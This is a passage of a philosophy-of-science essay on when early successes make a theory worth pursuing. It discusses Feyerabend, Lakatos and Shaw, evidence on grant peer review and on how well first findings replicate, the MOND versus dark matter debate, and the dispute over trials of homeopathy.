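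This is a problem for anyone who wants a fixed list of virtues for pursuit. Duerr and Fischer can accommodate it, because they leave the weights to the judgement of competent scientists, but their account then gives little guidance about when the weights should change. King doubts that a general account of pursuit-worthiness is possible, but his cases do not quite show that it is impossible. Physicists may have aimed throughout to learn as much as they could with the means available. Simple and unifying theories would have served this aim when a new machine was about to reach higher energies, and testable or unfamiliar ones may serve it better now.

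Physicists' work on these models is also not enough to show that they should pursue them. People who have trained on the LHC and have its data will naturally look for models that it can test, and King deliberately leaves aside whether they ought to be doing a different kind of physics. His argument is therefore strongest when the means of testing a model already exist. For example, physicists searched a discarded section of the LHC's beam pipe for magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, largely because the pipe was available, and King points out that nobody would have built the collider just to obtain it.

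## The view that promise cannot be judged in advance, and the evidence on prediction

Physicists who test a model because the equipment is at hand, and chemists who take up a theory because its first measurements came out right, expect the work to be worth doing. Paul Feyerabend, the philosopher best known for *Against Method* (1975), doubted that anyone could have good grounds for expecting this. He objected, in a 1981 passage that Fischer quotes, that asking for a guarantee of a theory's performance before pursuing it is "putting the cart before the horse", because only research on the theory could provide the guarantee. Scientists would then be acting on hope when they take up a new theory and on superstition when they turn one down.

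This doubt is broader than the complaint that Laudan's rule extrapolates from the past, because it applies to analogies and potential coherence as much as to a first correct prediction. It is also partly a factual claim, since people routinely judge research in advance and others can check how often they are right.

### Judging new ideas by present knowledge

In 2022 the philosopher Jamie Shaw restated Feyerabend's doubt as an argument about the knowledge we use to judge a theory's promise. These judgements must rely on the theories scientists currently accept, the methods they trust and their beliefs about what they can observe. But research on the theory, or other research in the meantime, might overturn some of this knowledge. Shaw concludes, in a passage quoted in *What Should We Do in Science?*, that we can recognize research as worth pursuing only "in retrospect". His example, which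 comes from Feyerabend, is Galileo, whose work conflicted with so much of what his contemporaries believed that any requirement to fit existing knowledge would have excluded it.

More recently, the philosopher Derek Turner predicted that nobody would ever know what colours the dinosaurs were. The prediction was reasonable given what people then knew about fossils. Palaeontologists later found that melanosomes, the tiny structures that contain pigment in feathers, sometimes survive in fossils and that their shapes indicate colour. A funder relying on Turner's prediction would have turned down a successful line of research.

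Some philosophers have argued that predicting the future of science is impossible in principle. Alasdair MacIntyre pointed out that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept without already having it. Someone in 1890 who predicted Bohr's stable orbits, for example, would have had to think of them first. Maurice Finocchiaro made a similar argument about evidence. Suppose a theory implies a surprising fact that nobody yet believes. If scientists had enough evidence for the theory, they would already believe the fact, so before the discovery they cannot predict it with confidence.

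These arguments show that scientists can't know in advance exactly what they will discover, but they need to know much less than that to decide whether to pursue a theory. *What Should We Do in Science?* gives the example of experiments on fusion power. The people who pay for them can't predict whether fusion will ever be commercially useful, but they can reasonably expect the experiments to help answer that question. Similarly, the physicists who released antihydrogen at CERN had good reason to think they would learn which way it fell.

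In *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*, Virmajoki (2023) recommends replacing prediction with a survey of possible futures. Virmajoki thinks philosophers should compare standards for pursuit by asking which futures each one would prepare scientists for. Šešelja and Straßer, for instance, want scientists to develop alternatives to accepted theories so that they have something to fall back on in a crisis. This makes sense if a crisis is possible, but the effort would be wasted if none ever came. Comparing standards this way would make hidden assumptions easier to see, but it is only a partial answer to Feyerabend, because Virmajoki deliberately leaves aside how likely the different futures are. A funder who has listed the possible futures still needs some idea of their chances before dividing a budget.

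### Lakatos's concession

Feyerabend's best-known use of this argument was against Lakatos, who wanted to distinguish progressive research programmes from degenerating ones while allowing for temporary failure. Lakatos thought scientists could protect the core of a programme by changing other assumptions when a prediction failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes a case in which such patience proved justified. If the Earth goes round the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against more distant ones during the year. Astronomers failed to detect any shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory in 1543. They succeeded in 1838, when they had good enough telescopes, long after they had accepted that the Earth moves.

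In 1970, Feyerabend asked how long scientists should wait for a struggling programme to recover. If it can recover after a bad decade, it might also recover after a bad century, so its supporters never have to give it up because of its record. What looks like decline, he wrote, "may be the beginning of a much longer period of advance". He concluded that "progressive" and "degenerating" were "verbal ornaments" with no consequences for what anyone should do.

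Lakatos conceded a great deal in reply. He had earlier explained that rejecting a programme means deciding to stop working on it. But in 1971, as Nyrup reports, he wrote that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, "and even after". The scientist need only admit how badly the programme has done. "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game," he wrote, as long as one does not deceive oneself about the risk.

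Lakatos defended this position by distinguishing appraisal from advice. He held that philosophers could say how well a research programme was doing, but that it was not their job to tell scientists what to work on. Feyerabend replied that standards that never tell anyone what to do are hardly different from no standards.

Lakatos still thought that journals should refuse papers from degenerating programmes and that foundations should refuse to fund them. Nyrup objects that this is inconsistent. If the chance of recovery gives a scientist a good reason to continue, it also gives a foundation some reason to pay for the work. The scientist, in turn, should take seriously any good reasons the foundation has to refuse. Lakatos's position would also leave many scientists with little real freedom, since most research needs money and somewhere to publish.

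Lakatos never published a fuller answer. Feyerabend sent him successive drafts of the argument during the six years before Lakatos's sudden death in 1974. In his surviving letters, Lakatos joked about the demolition to come but gave no counterargument.

That same year, his student Peter Urbach used Lakatos's method to compare two research programmes on why groups differ in their average scores on intelligence tests, one based on environment and the other on heredity. With Lakatos's encouragement, he concluded that the environmental programme was degenerating compared with its rival. In 1987, James Flynn showed that people were scoring much higher than their parents' or grandparents' generation had. Heredity could not explain these differences, because the generations were genetically alike. The environmental programme took the lead only thirteen years after Urbach had judged it degenerating,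 which was an embarrassment for Lakatos's method.

This reversal is a good example of what Feyerabend had in mind, and a funder who had followed Urbach's judgement would have made a mistake. But one reversal does not show that such judgements are worthless. Their value depends on how often degenerating programmes recover compared with how often progressive ones continue to do well, and a single case is not enough to estimate either rate.

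### The hunter and the mountain roads

Philip Quinn replied to Lakatos in 1972 with the example of a hunter who can hunt either tigers or rabbits. She kills only half of the animals she shoots at, and a wounded tiger is very dangerous. If a rabbit skin has a value of 1, a tiger skin 10, and an attack by a wounded tiger −100, then shooting at a rabbit has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while shooting at a tiger has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. The hunter should choose rabbits, and hunting tigers is unreasonable even if she is honest with herself about the danger.

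Failure usually harms scientists much less than it harms the hunter, so taking risks is more often reasonable for them. They may lose a few years on a theory that fails, and they may learn something useful from it. But Quinn's point still applies. Whether a risk is worth taking depends on the chances and on what there is to gain or lose, and admitting the risk does not replace weighing them.

Musgrave (1976), in *Method or Madness?*, answered Feyerabend more directly. In his example, a traveller can take either of two roads around a mountain, one usually clear and the other often blocked. An avalanche could block either road in the next five minutes, but the traveller still has a good reason to choose the one that is usually clear. Similarly, a poor programme might recover and a good one might fail, but that does not make them equally good choices.

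Both examples assume that the past is some guide to the future. Lakatos officially rejected this assumption, following his teacher Karl Popper, and Nyrup suggests that this may be partly why Lakatos gave in to Feyerabend. Musgrave therefore offered another argument, that scientists can compare the best and worst results each programme might produce without knowing how likely it is to succeed. Lavoisier's mistaken prediction about oxygen in acids was therefore worth testing, because chemists stood to learn something important whatever the result. Joseph Priestley's rival phlogiston theory offered at best ad hoc explanations of facts already discovered through Lavoisier's programme.

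This argument gives scientists a reason to pursue a bold theory before it has had any success, but it still requires some knowledge of the future. Nyrup notes that a thorough sceptic would say that both programmes might lead to anything, leaving no difference to compare. A less extreme critic could say that Musgrave underestimated phlogiston. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang has argued that chemists abandoned it too early.

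Nyrup thinks the thorough sceptic's argument is valid, but sees no reason to accept its premise that the future of research is so unpredictable. He also doubts that Feyerabend believed this premise. Feyerabend was mainly attacking the idea that a few simple rules, independent of values and circumstances, could govern all of science. If so, his argument is good against rules such as "abandon any programme that has made no successful predictions for ten years", but much weaker against the claim that such a record is one reason to look elsewhere, which other reasons could outweigh.

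### Shaw's equivalence principle

Shaw defends a version of Feyerabend's view that applies to only part of science. His equivalence principle is that "we can treat all research proposals as equally viable forerunners of success." Fischer explains that the choice between projects is a matter of taste where the principle holds. A funder might as well draw lots, and several national funders now do this for some grants, usually after reviewers have removed the weakest applications.

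The principle applies to what Shaw calls luxury science, such as experiments to test whether black holes emit the radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted. It does not apply to what he calls urgent science, such as developing a vaccine during a pandemic. People need the results of urgent science by a certain time for practical or moral reasons, whereas luxury science has no such deadline. Shaw supports this division with studies that compare reviewers' scores with later results, such as citation counts. According to Shaw, reviewers can predict success to some extent over periods of less than five years, but not over longer ones.

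Fischer objects that basic research has deadlines too. Researchers need results to build a career, so few will join a project that will produce nothing for decades. The project may then collapse, and its results will be lost. Particle physicists have a similar worry about the gap between the Large Hadron Collider and its successor. If no large experiment is running, young physicists will have nothing to train on, and the field may lose skills it needs later. In these cases a delay would mean losing knowledge as well as harming careers, whereas Shaw treats the wish for quick results in basic research as a matter of promotion and prestige.

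This is a convincing objection to Shaw's claim that basic research has no timetable, but it does not refute the equivalence principle. If reviewers can't foresee which experiments will succeed over twenty years, a deadline doesn't enable them to, even when the field will collapse without a good choice. Shaw could therefore accept everything Fischer says about deadlines and still recommend drawing lots.

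Another of Fischer's points is a more serious problem for Shaw. Fischer suggests that a clearly stated need makes research predictable, because people can then define the project and check its progress step by step. Vaccine developers, for example, know what their product has to do. Basic research is often harder to predict because unexpected results may change its direction, but some of it also has a well-defined question and a method for answering it. The antihydrogen experiment was not urgent, yet physicists could say in advance what they would measure and what each result would mean. If Fischer is right, Shaw's distinction between urgent and luxury science does not match the distinction between predictable and unpredictable research.

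Charles Peirce had given a different reason for doubting that scientists could treat all ideas as equal. He wrote that someone who examined every foolish theory he could imagine would never find the true one "short of a miracle". The equivalence principle is more plausible when it concerns only serious proposals from competent researchers, and most of the data are about such proposals.

### What reviewers' scores predict

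The largest studies of reviewers' judgements use grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the country's public medical research. Panels of scientists score each application, and the NIH gives most of its money to the applications with the best scores. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, followed more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score that was worse by one standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary) went with 7 per cent fewer publications, 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer patents. Better scores still went with better results after Li and Agha accounted for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions. The panels therefore seem to have learned something from the proposals as well as from the applicants' reputations.

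In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They considered only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 per cent, because the NIH was by then often funding only about one application in ten. Within this group, the scores were poor at distinguishing highly productive grants from those that produced little.

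The two findings are compatible. Suppose the correlation between scores and later output is 0.1, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. A study of 100,000 grants would detect this easily. But if scores and output both follow the usual bell curve, then in a randomly chosen pair of grants, the one with the better score will be more productive only about 53 per cent of the time. A panel like this would do slightly better than chance over thousands of decisions but would barely help with any single one.

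Reviewers also disagree with each other. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH's procedure with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. On average, two scores for the same application were no closer together than two scores for different applications. The sample was small, but the result suggests that scores may predict so little partly because they depend mainly on who reads the application.

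These studies support something close to Shaw's principle for choices among good proposals. They can't show that good proposals are no better than bad ones, or how many excellent ideas the panels turned down, because few people carried out the proposals the NIH rejected. The studies are also about projects, most of which apply accepted theories to new problems. A panel that is poor at predicting which of two cancer studies will have more citations might still recognize that a new theory of the atom deserves work.

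Citations are an imperfect measure of success because they show that other researchers paid attention to a paper, not that it was right. The attention may also come late. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017) examined research articles from 2001 in all scientific fields. They counted an article as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and as more novel if the combinations were more unlikely. Highly novel articles were more likely than others to be among the most cited 1 per cent in the long run, but the usual citation measures undervalued them over the first few years, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals. A funder who judges success by early citations will therefore tend to miss such work. These data do not show whether judging early success by correct predictions has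 the same bias.

### How first findings hold up

Medicine provides better evidence about early empirical success because researchers often repeat each other's trials. In *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, John Ioannidis (2005) collected 49 clinical studies that had each been cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 45 had reported that a treatment worked. He then looked for later studies of the same questions that were larger or better controlled.

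| What later research found | Studies | Share of the 45 |
|---|---|---|
| It confirmed the effect | 20 | 44% |
| It found a weaker effect | 7 | 16% |
| It contradicted the effect | 7 | 16% |
| Nobody had tested the claim much further | 11 | 24% |

Of the 34 claims that later research tested, 20 (59 per cent) held up fully. Five of the six studies that had not assigned patients to treatments at random reported effects that later research contradicted or found to be weaker, compared with nine of the 39 randomized trials. For example, large studies found that people who chose to take vitamin E had less heart disease, but randomized trials did not find this benefit. People who take vitamins probably differ from other people in many ways that affect their hearts.

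Ioannidis chose famous studies, which were not necessarily the first on their subjects. Tiago Pereira, Ralph Horwitz and Ioannidis came closer to measuring first successes in *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions* (2012). They searched a large collection of medical reviews for treatments that showed a very large effect in the first published trial. They counted an effect as very large if the odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome with and without the treatment, was at least 5. In a sample of these cases, including later trials made the effect smaller 90 per cent of the time, and the median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20.

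If half of untreated patients recover, an odds ratio of 11.88 means that about 92 per cent of treated patients recover, and one of 4.20 means that about 81 per cent do. Someone who believed the first trial would have been too optimistic about the typical treatment, but the trial would usually still have been a good reason to run another, because even the smaller effect is well worth knowing about.

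Effects can shrink like this even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose that many treatments each improve patients' scores by 2 points, and that chance typically moves the result of a small trial up or down by 2 points. About 16 per cent of the trials will then show an improvement of at least 4 points. If people notice only those trials, the average improvement they see will be about 5 points, two and a half times the real one, and the treatments will seem to get worse in later trials. Similarly, if many theorists make risky predictions and people remember only the most impressive successes, the remembered theories will on average be less good than those successes suggest.

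Psychologists have found a similar pattern. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies and found systematically smaller effects than the originals, a result cited in *How can we make sound replication decisions* (Davis-Stober et al., 2025). The average effect was a correlation of about 0.40 in the original studies and about 0.20 in the replications. The share of studies reporting a statistically significant result fell from 97 per cent to 36 per cent. However, studies with stronger original evidence were more likely to replicate, and the strength of this evidence predicted replication better than the characteristics of the research teams did.

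Researchers could also foresee some of the failures. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) let psychologists bet on which of these studies would replicate. The market prices correctly predicted the outcome for 71 per cent of the 41 studies whose replications were complete. This is only modestly better than predicting that every study would fail, which would have been right for about 64 per cent of the studies in the project as a whole. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can judge research in advance, but the bettors only had to predict whether a known finding would appear again, which is much easier than predicting what a theory will explain in twenty years.

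### Drugs that pass their first tests

The most complete figures on early and later success come from drug development. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, usually in a small number of people. Phase II trials look for the first signs that it works, and phase III trials test whether it works in larger groups. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, and its partners followed 9,704 drug programmes in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021).

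| Stage the drug has reached | Chance of passing to the next stage | Chance of eventual approval |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52.0% | 7.9% |
| Phase II | 28.9% | 15.1% |
| Phase III | 57.8% | 52.4% |
| Review by regulators | 90.6% | 90.6% |

A drug entering phase II had about a 15 per cent chance of approval, and one that had passed it had about a 52 per cent chance, three and a half times as high. Passing phase I only roughly doubled a drug's chances, which makes sense because a drug can be safe without doing any good. An early success is therefore more informative when the early test resembles the later one. Yet nearly half of the drugs that passed phase II were never approved.

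Companies also abandon drugs when they run out of money or a competitor reaches the market first, so these rates do not measure only whether the drugs worked. The drugs that go on to phase III are the ones with the best phase II results, so those results are likely to be inflated in the same way as those of the striking first trials.

Some signs of promise are available before a drug's first trial in humans. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Eric Minikel and colleagues (2024) found that drug programmes were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when genetic evidence linked the drug's target to the disease. For example, people with a particular variant of the gene for a protein might be less likely to develop the disease, which suggests that a drug acting on the protein could help. Genetic evidence of this kind concerns a causal hypothesis about the disease, so it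 is closer to a theory's early success than a reviewer's score is. Shaw could reply that drug development is urgent science, where he already accepts that some prediction is possible.

Figures like these would be much harder to produce for theories. Databases include a drug when it enters trials, before anyone knows whether it will work, so the failures remain in the count. Historians mostly write about theories that succeeded or that failed in an interesting way. Bohr's model and Fresnel's wave theory are famous partly because their early successes led to more, while a theory that made one correct prediction and then had no further success may have left only a few forgotten papers. To estimate how often a first success leads to others, someone would have to list all the theories in a field that had made one correct prediction by a certain date, including the forgotten ones, and find out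 what happened to each.

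## Scientists who hold that early success is not enough

Modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND) is Mordehai Milgrom's alternative to dark matter. Astronomers have confirmed its predictions about galaxies for decades, yet most cosmologists remain sceptical of it. Medicine has a similar dispute about treatments such as homeopathy. Small trials sometimes favour these treatments, but critics say that nobody should run larger trials. The critics in both disputes know about the early successes, but some deny that these are a reason to continue, and others think that something else outweighs them.

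### Milgrom's law

By Newton's laws, stars and gas far from the centre of a galaxy should orbit more slowly than those closer in, just as the outer planets move more slowly than the inner ones. Astronomers find instead that the speed stays roughly constant out to great distances. Most suppose that a halo of dark matter surrounds each galaxy and adds to its gravity. Milgrom proposed in 1983 that there is no such halo, and that Newton's dynamics fails at accelerations below a new constant of nature, a₀, of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. An object accelerating from rest at this rate would take more than 7,000 years to reach 100 kilometres an hour.

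Desmond (2025), in *Modified Newtonian Dynamics*, gives the proposal in the form

g = ν(g_N/a₀) × g_N,

where g_N is the acceleration that Newton's law gives for the visible matter and g is the acceleration that astronomers observe. The function ν is close to 1 when g_N is much larger than a₀, so nothing changes in everyday conditions. When g_N is much smaller than a₀, ν is close to √(a₀/g_N), which makes g equal to √(a₀g_N). For a circular orbit at distance r around a mass M, g is V²/r and g_N is GM/r², where V is the orbital speed and G is Newton's gravitational constant. So V²/r = √(a₀GM)/r, and the distance cancels:

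V⁴ = a₀GM.

For a galaxy with 60 billion times the mass of the sun, this gives an orbital speed of about 176 kilometres a second, however far out the orbit is. Without dark matter, Newton's law gives about 92 kilometres a second at 100,000 light-years from the centre, and 65 at twice that distance.

Milgrom built the theory to produce constant rotation speeds, so they were not a novel prediction. But the formula also implies that the speed depends only on how much ordinary matter a galaxy contains, and that this mass is proportional to the fourth power of the speed, so a galaxy with 16 times the mass rotates twice as fast. Astronomers had known since 1977 that brighter spiral galaxies rotate faster, but they first measured the relation between speed and the total mass of stars and gas in 2000. The measured exponent was between about 3.5 and 4, close to Milgrom's 4, while the simplest assumption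 about dark matter halos gives 3.

The theory also predicts a galaxy's whole rotation curve, the graph of speed against distance, from the distribution of its visible matter. Desmond thinks the best evidence for MOND is the radial acceleration relation, which compares g with g_N at many points in many galaxies. In a sample of 147 galaxies with 2,696 measurements, the points lie close to a single curve of the kind Milgrom's formula describes. They scatter around it by about 8 per cent if astronomers correct for errors in each galaxy's distance, tilt and ratio of mass to light, and by about 21 per cent in a simpler analysis. Duerr and Wolf (2023), in *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*, add that each feature in the distribution of a galaxy's light has a matching feature in its rotation curve, which is surprising if most of the mass is dark. Although they criticize MOND,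 they grant that it predicts better than the standard cosmological model on the scale of galaxies.

### Clusters, Saturn and the early universe

MOND does much worse on other scales. Clusters of galaxies also seem to contain more mass than astronomers can see, and MOND accounts for only part of the difference. Combes (2026), in *Modified Newtonian Dynamics and galaxy clusters*, finds that MOND reduces the mass clusters need by a factor of 4 to 10 but still leaves them short by about half the mass of their gas.

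The best-known example is the Bullet Cluster, a pair of galaxy clusters that have passed through each other. The collision slowed the hot gas, which makes up most of the ordinary matter, but not the galaxies. How the pair bends light from more distant objects indicates that much of the mass is with the galaxies. *On the residual missing mass of the Bullet Cluster* (Famaey, 2026) concludes that even in MOND the pair needs unseen mass that went through the collision as the galaxies did, which is how dark matter should behave. Supporters of MOND can reply that astronomers have undercounted faint stars and the remnants of dead ones. *Exploring the dark sector through galaxy dynamics in clusters* (2026) points out that this reply depends on assumptions about which stars the clusters contain and where the remnants lie.

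Measurements in the solar system also count against MOND. The sun's pull on the planets is far stronger than a₀, but in MOND the pull of the Milky Way should still slightly distort the sun's gravity and shift Saturn's orbit. Radio tracking of the Cassini spacecraft, which orbited Saturn from 2004 to 2017, gave a distortion of 3 ± 3 in units of 10⁻²⁷ per second squared. Newton's theory predicts 0, and the classic versions of MOND predict about 35. Milgrom left the exact shape of ν open, so physicists could remove the conflict by making the change from Newton's law to Milgrom's more abrupt. But a gradual change fits the rotation curves much better, and Desmond puts the mismatch at about 9 standard deviations.

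Cosmology raises a further problem, because Milgrom's formula modifies Newton's theory and cosmologists need a relativistic one. Much of their evidence comes from the cosmic microwave background, light left over from the early universe. Its temperature varies slightly across the sky, and a graph of how strongly it varies at each angular scale has a series of peaks. According to *The relevance of the cosmic microwave background for cosmology* (2026), the astronomer Stacy McGaugh predicted in 1999 how the heights of the first two peaks would compare if the universe contained only ordinary matter. But *Is MOND an Emergent Effective Law of a Complex Dark Matter Sector?* (2026) lists the relation between the second and third peaks among MOND's failures, and adds that under MOND too much structure forms too early. Some researchers have combined MOND with low-mass, fast-moving particles, which brings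 back a kind of dark matter. *How does a MOND cosmology fare on Gpc scales?* (2026) reports that simulations of such a universe do not match the observed large-scale structure.

### The test with double stars

Wide binaries seemed to offer a cleaner test. These are pairs of stars that orbit each other thousands of times farther apart than the Earth is from the sun. The stars pull on each other so weakly that MOND should apply, and nobody expects a dark matter halo to affect such a small system. Classic versions of MOND predict that the stars move about 20 per cent faster than Newton's law predicts.

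Astronomers have run this test repeatedly and disagree about the result. By 2025, one team had rejected a standard version of MOND at 16 standard deviations, and another had rejected Newton's law at 5.8. Desmond warns that even the best models in the first analysis fitted the data poorly. The results of 2026 are no more uniform:

- *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries*, from February, finds no sign of the extra 20 per cent after strict checks on the data.
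- *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits*, from March, also favours Newton, but mentions another team that measured gravity at about 1.6 times its Newtonian strength in 36 pairs.
- *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests*, from July, answers these criticisms and still finds the anomaly.
- Saad and Ting, in *High-Precision Differential Radial Velocities of C3PO Wide Binaries*, used more precise speeds for 57 pairs in October. They found a conflict with the usual value of a₀ of 2.5 or 1.5 standard deviations, depending on the shape of ν.

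A pair of stars can appear to move too fast because of an unseen third star, or because the two are unrelated and only lie in the same direction. Most mistakes in choosing the sample therefore look like evidence for MOND, so the positive results deserve less trust than the negative ones. The Gaia satellite's next data release, due in December 2026, should provide far more pairs. Whatever the release shows, the dispute is a good reason to continue this particular test, because the stars are nearby and the data will exist anyway.

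### What forty years of galaxy predictions are worth

MOND's defenders appeal mainly to its predictions. They also argue that nothing could falsify the dark matter hypothesis and that experiments have not found dark matter particles, according to *Why Did the Dark Matter Hypothesis Supersede Modified Gravity in the 1980s?* (2025). But in September 2026 the LZ collaboration, which watches ten tonnes of liquid xenon for collisions with dark matter, claimed to have detected one such particle, as McGaugh reported in *You have one (1) dark matter particle detection*.

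The astrophysicist David Merritt made the most ambitious case for MOND in 2020. Using Lakatos's standards, he argued that MOND's novel predictions make research on it progressive, while the standard cosmological model is degenerating. He concluded that scientists should give up the standard model in favour of MOND.

Duerr and Wolf reply that Merritt has misapplied Lakatos. They find little in MOND beyond Milgrom's formula that could serve as the core of a research programme or guide its development. The successful predictions come from this formula and the non-relativistic theories built on it. Physicists later constructed relativistic versions largely by trial and error, and observation has not confirmed any new predictions from them. Duerr and Wolf also point out that Lakatos refused to give advice about future research, so his standards could not support Merritt's conclusion even if MOND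 met them.

Duerr and Wolf then apply Laudan's rule, which does concern pursuit. Physicists took more than twenty years to develop TeVeS, a version of MOND that met the basic requirements for a relativistic theory of gravity. Progress over the next decade was slow, and cosmological evidence then refuted the theory. A modified version, which Duerr and Wolf call RMOND, survived that evidence, but few people have studied how it handles black holes or neutron stars. Duerr and Wolf conclude that MOND is making progress, though plausibly more slowly than research based on general relativity.

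This conclusion depends heavily on which problems count. Duerr and Wolf consider only problems that are significant by the standards of mainstream gravitational research, and they explicitly exclude the puzzles about individual galaxies, which MOND solves best. Their reason is that data on galaxies are messier than data on the solar system or the microwave background. But a supporter of MOND would not accept the exclusion, and McGaugh complains that the two sides no longer agree on "what even counts as evidence". In 2011, McGaugh reported that galaxies rich in gas rotate as MOND predicts. The physicist Sean Carroll answered in *Dark Matter*, a post on the blog Preposterous Universe, that this was no evidence at all against dark matter. Whether Carroll was right depends on how likely the same pattern would be if the galaxies had dark halos. This is hard to calculate because it depends on the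 complicated history of how galaxies form.

Duerr and Wolf's conclusion about pursuit is also milder than their criticism suggests. They call MOND's record on most methodological standards largely damning, but think its supporters can reasonably ask for more time. They add that other physicists already discuss this work at least as much as other minority research. So they mainly object to accepting MOND and abandoning the standard model for it, and a small group could keep working on MOND without contradicting them. Desmond describes the failures in detail but likewise thinks MOND may still lead to an important insight.

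### Positive trials of implausible treatments

In medicine, some critics do want the research to stop. David Gorski and Steven Novella (2014), in *Clinical trials of integrative medicine*, object to randomized trials of treatments whose supposed mechanism contradicts well-established physics or chemistry. Their examples include reiki, in which healers claim to channel energy through their hands, and homeopathy. A common homeopathic strength, 30C, involves diluting a substance a hundredfold, thirty times over, to one part in 10⁶⁰. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so a remedy made from them would almost certainly contain none. For homeopathy to work as its supporters say, water would have to keep an effect of a substance no longer in it.

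The two doctors call their approach science-based medicine, as opposed to evidence-based medicine. Pulse, a British magazine for doctors, reports that they want researchers to run clinical trials only of biologically plausible treatments. Under this standard, a positive pilot trial (a small trial that researchers run before deciding on a larger one) does not make up for a lack of prior plausibility.

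Suppose a pilot study gives a positive result 80 per cent of the time if a treatment works and 5 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the treatment works by 80/5, or 16. Suppose a larger trial is positive 90 per cent of the time if the treatment works and also 5 per cent of the time if it doesn't. If the trial's errors are independent of the pilot's, a second positive result multiplies the odds by a further 90/5, or 18.

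| Chance that the treatment works before any trial | After a positive pilot | After a positive larger trial too |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 98.6% |
| 1% | 14% | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 2.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.03% |

The third row is easier to understand as a count. Of 100,000 treatments that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, 10 work, and about 8 of these have a positive pilot. About 5,000 of the treatments that don't work also have a positive pilot. A doctor who ran a larger trial after every positive pilot would spend nearly all the money on useless treatments.

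The pilot result multiplies the odds by 16 in every row, so it is equally strong evidence in each. The calculation therefore supports the claim that positive pilots of homeopathy leave the chance of success very small, but not the claim that they count for nothing.

### The reply from those who put trials first

On the opposing view, trials should determine whether a treatment works, and theories about its mechanism can wait. The blog Skeptical Science praises Gorski and Novella's article but also quotes the principle that "all proposed treatments must be tested objectively". Some practitioners want trials too. *Clinical trials of magic* (2014), a post on the blog Respectful Insolence, quotes a reiki healer disappointed by the proposal to end the trials.

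Those who think early success is reason enough to pursue a theory can point out that doctors have often discovered what works before they knew why. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna hospital wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths among new mothers fell sharply, although nobody yet had a theory of germs. Gorski and Novella can answer that a treatment with an unknown mechanism differs from one that could work only if much of chemistry were wrong. This is a fair answer, but it requires the accepted theory to be secure. Some of Semmelweis's colleagues also thought his idea conflicted with what they knew about disease, and they knew far less about disease than chemists now know about molecules.

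Another reply is that enough good trials should overcome any doubt. In the third row of the table, two more positive large trials would raise the chance from 2.8 to about 90 per cent, but only if the trials' errors are independent. Patients in all of them might, for example, guess which treatment they were receiving and report what they expected to feel. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that such a flaw would make every trial positive even though the treatment is useless. However many trials there are, they can then multiply the odds by no more than 100, so a chance of 1 in 10,000 never rises above about 1 per cent. Someone who puts trials first could fairly say that this is a reason to run better trials rather than fewer.

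It is less clear who would learn anything from such trials. If the larger trial is negative, someone who gave the treatment a 50 per cent chance of working should lower that to about 10 per cent, while someone who gave it 1 in 10,000 should lower that to about 1 in 95,000. Critics would learn almost nothing from this result, but believers and undecided patients would learn a lot, which is a good reason to test a treatment that many people already use. Gorski and Novella reject this reason partly because they doubt that trials change supporters' minds. PainScience, a website about pain treatments, makes the same point and criticizes researchers for repeatedly studying homeopathy and reiki without learning anything new. If supporters do ignore negative results, most of the benefit disappears, although a first rigorous trial would still have been more useful than a tenth.

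### Sorting the objections

These critics object to implausibility, conflict with accepted theory, success in only one domain, cost, and the credibility that research lends to its subject. DiMarco and Khalifa (2022), in *Sins of inquiry*, offer a way to tell such objections apart. They treat research as asking and answering questions, and hold that people can criticize it for breaking the norms of doing so. They call these norms apokritic, from a Greek word for giving an answer. Fischer sets out the two forms the norms take:

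- **Obligation.** If a question about something has a certain feature, then some scientists with a certain capability should pursue it.
- **Prohibition.** If a question about something has a certain bug, then no scientist should pursue it.

During a pandemic, for instance, people could criticize scientists who were able to work on a vaccine but didn't. People could also criticize an experiment that made laboratory animals suffer unnecessarily. A stronger consideration can override either kind of norm.

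An early success can be one of the features of a question that create an obligation to pursue it. A scientist might deny that the question has this feature, and so see no reason in it to continue, or might accept the feature but think it is outweighed by a flaw or by another question that deserves pursuit more.

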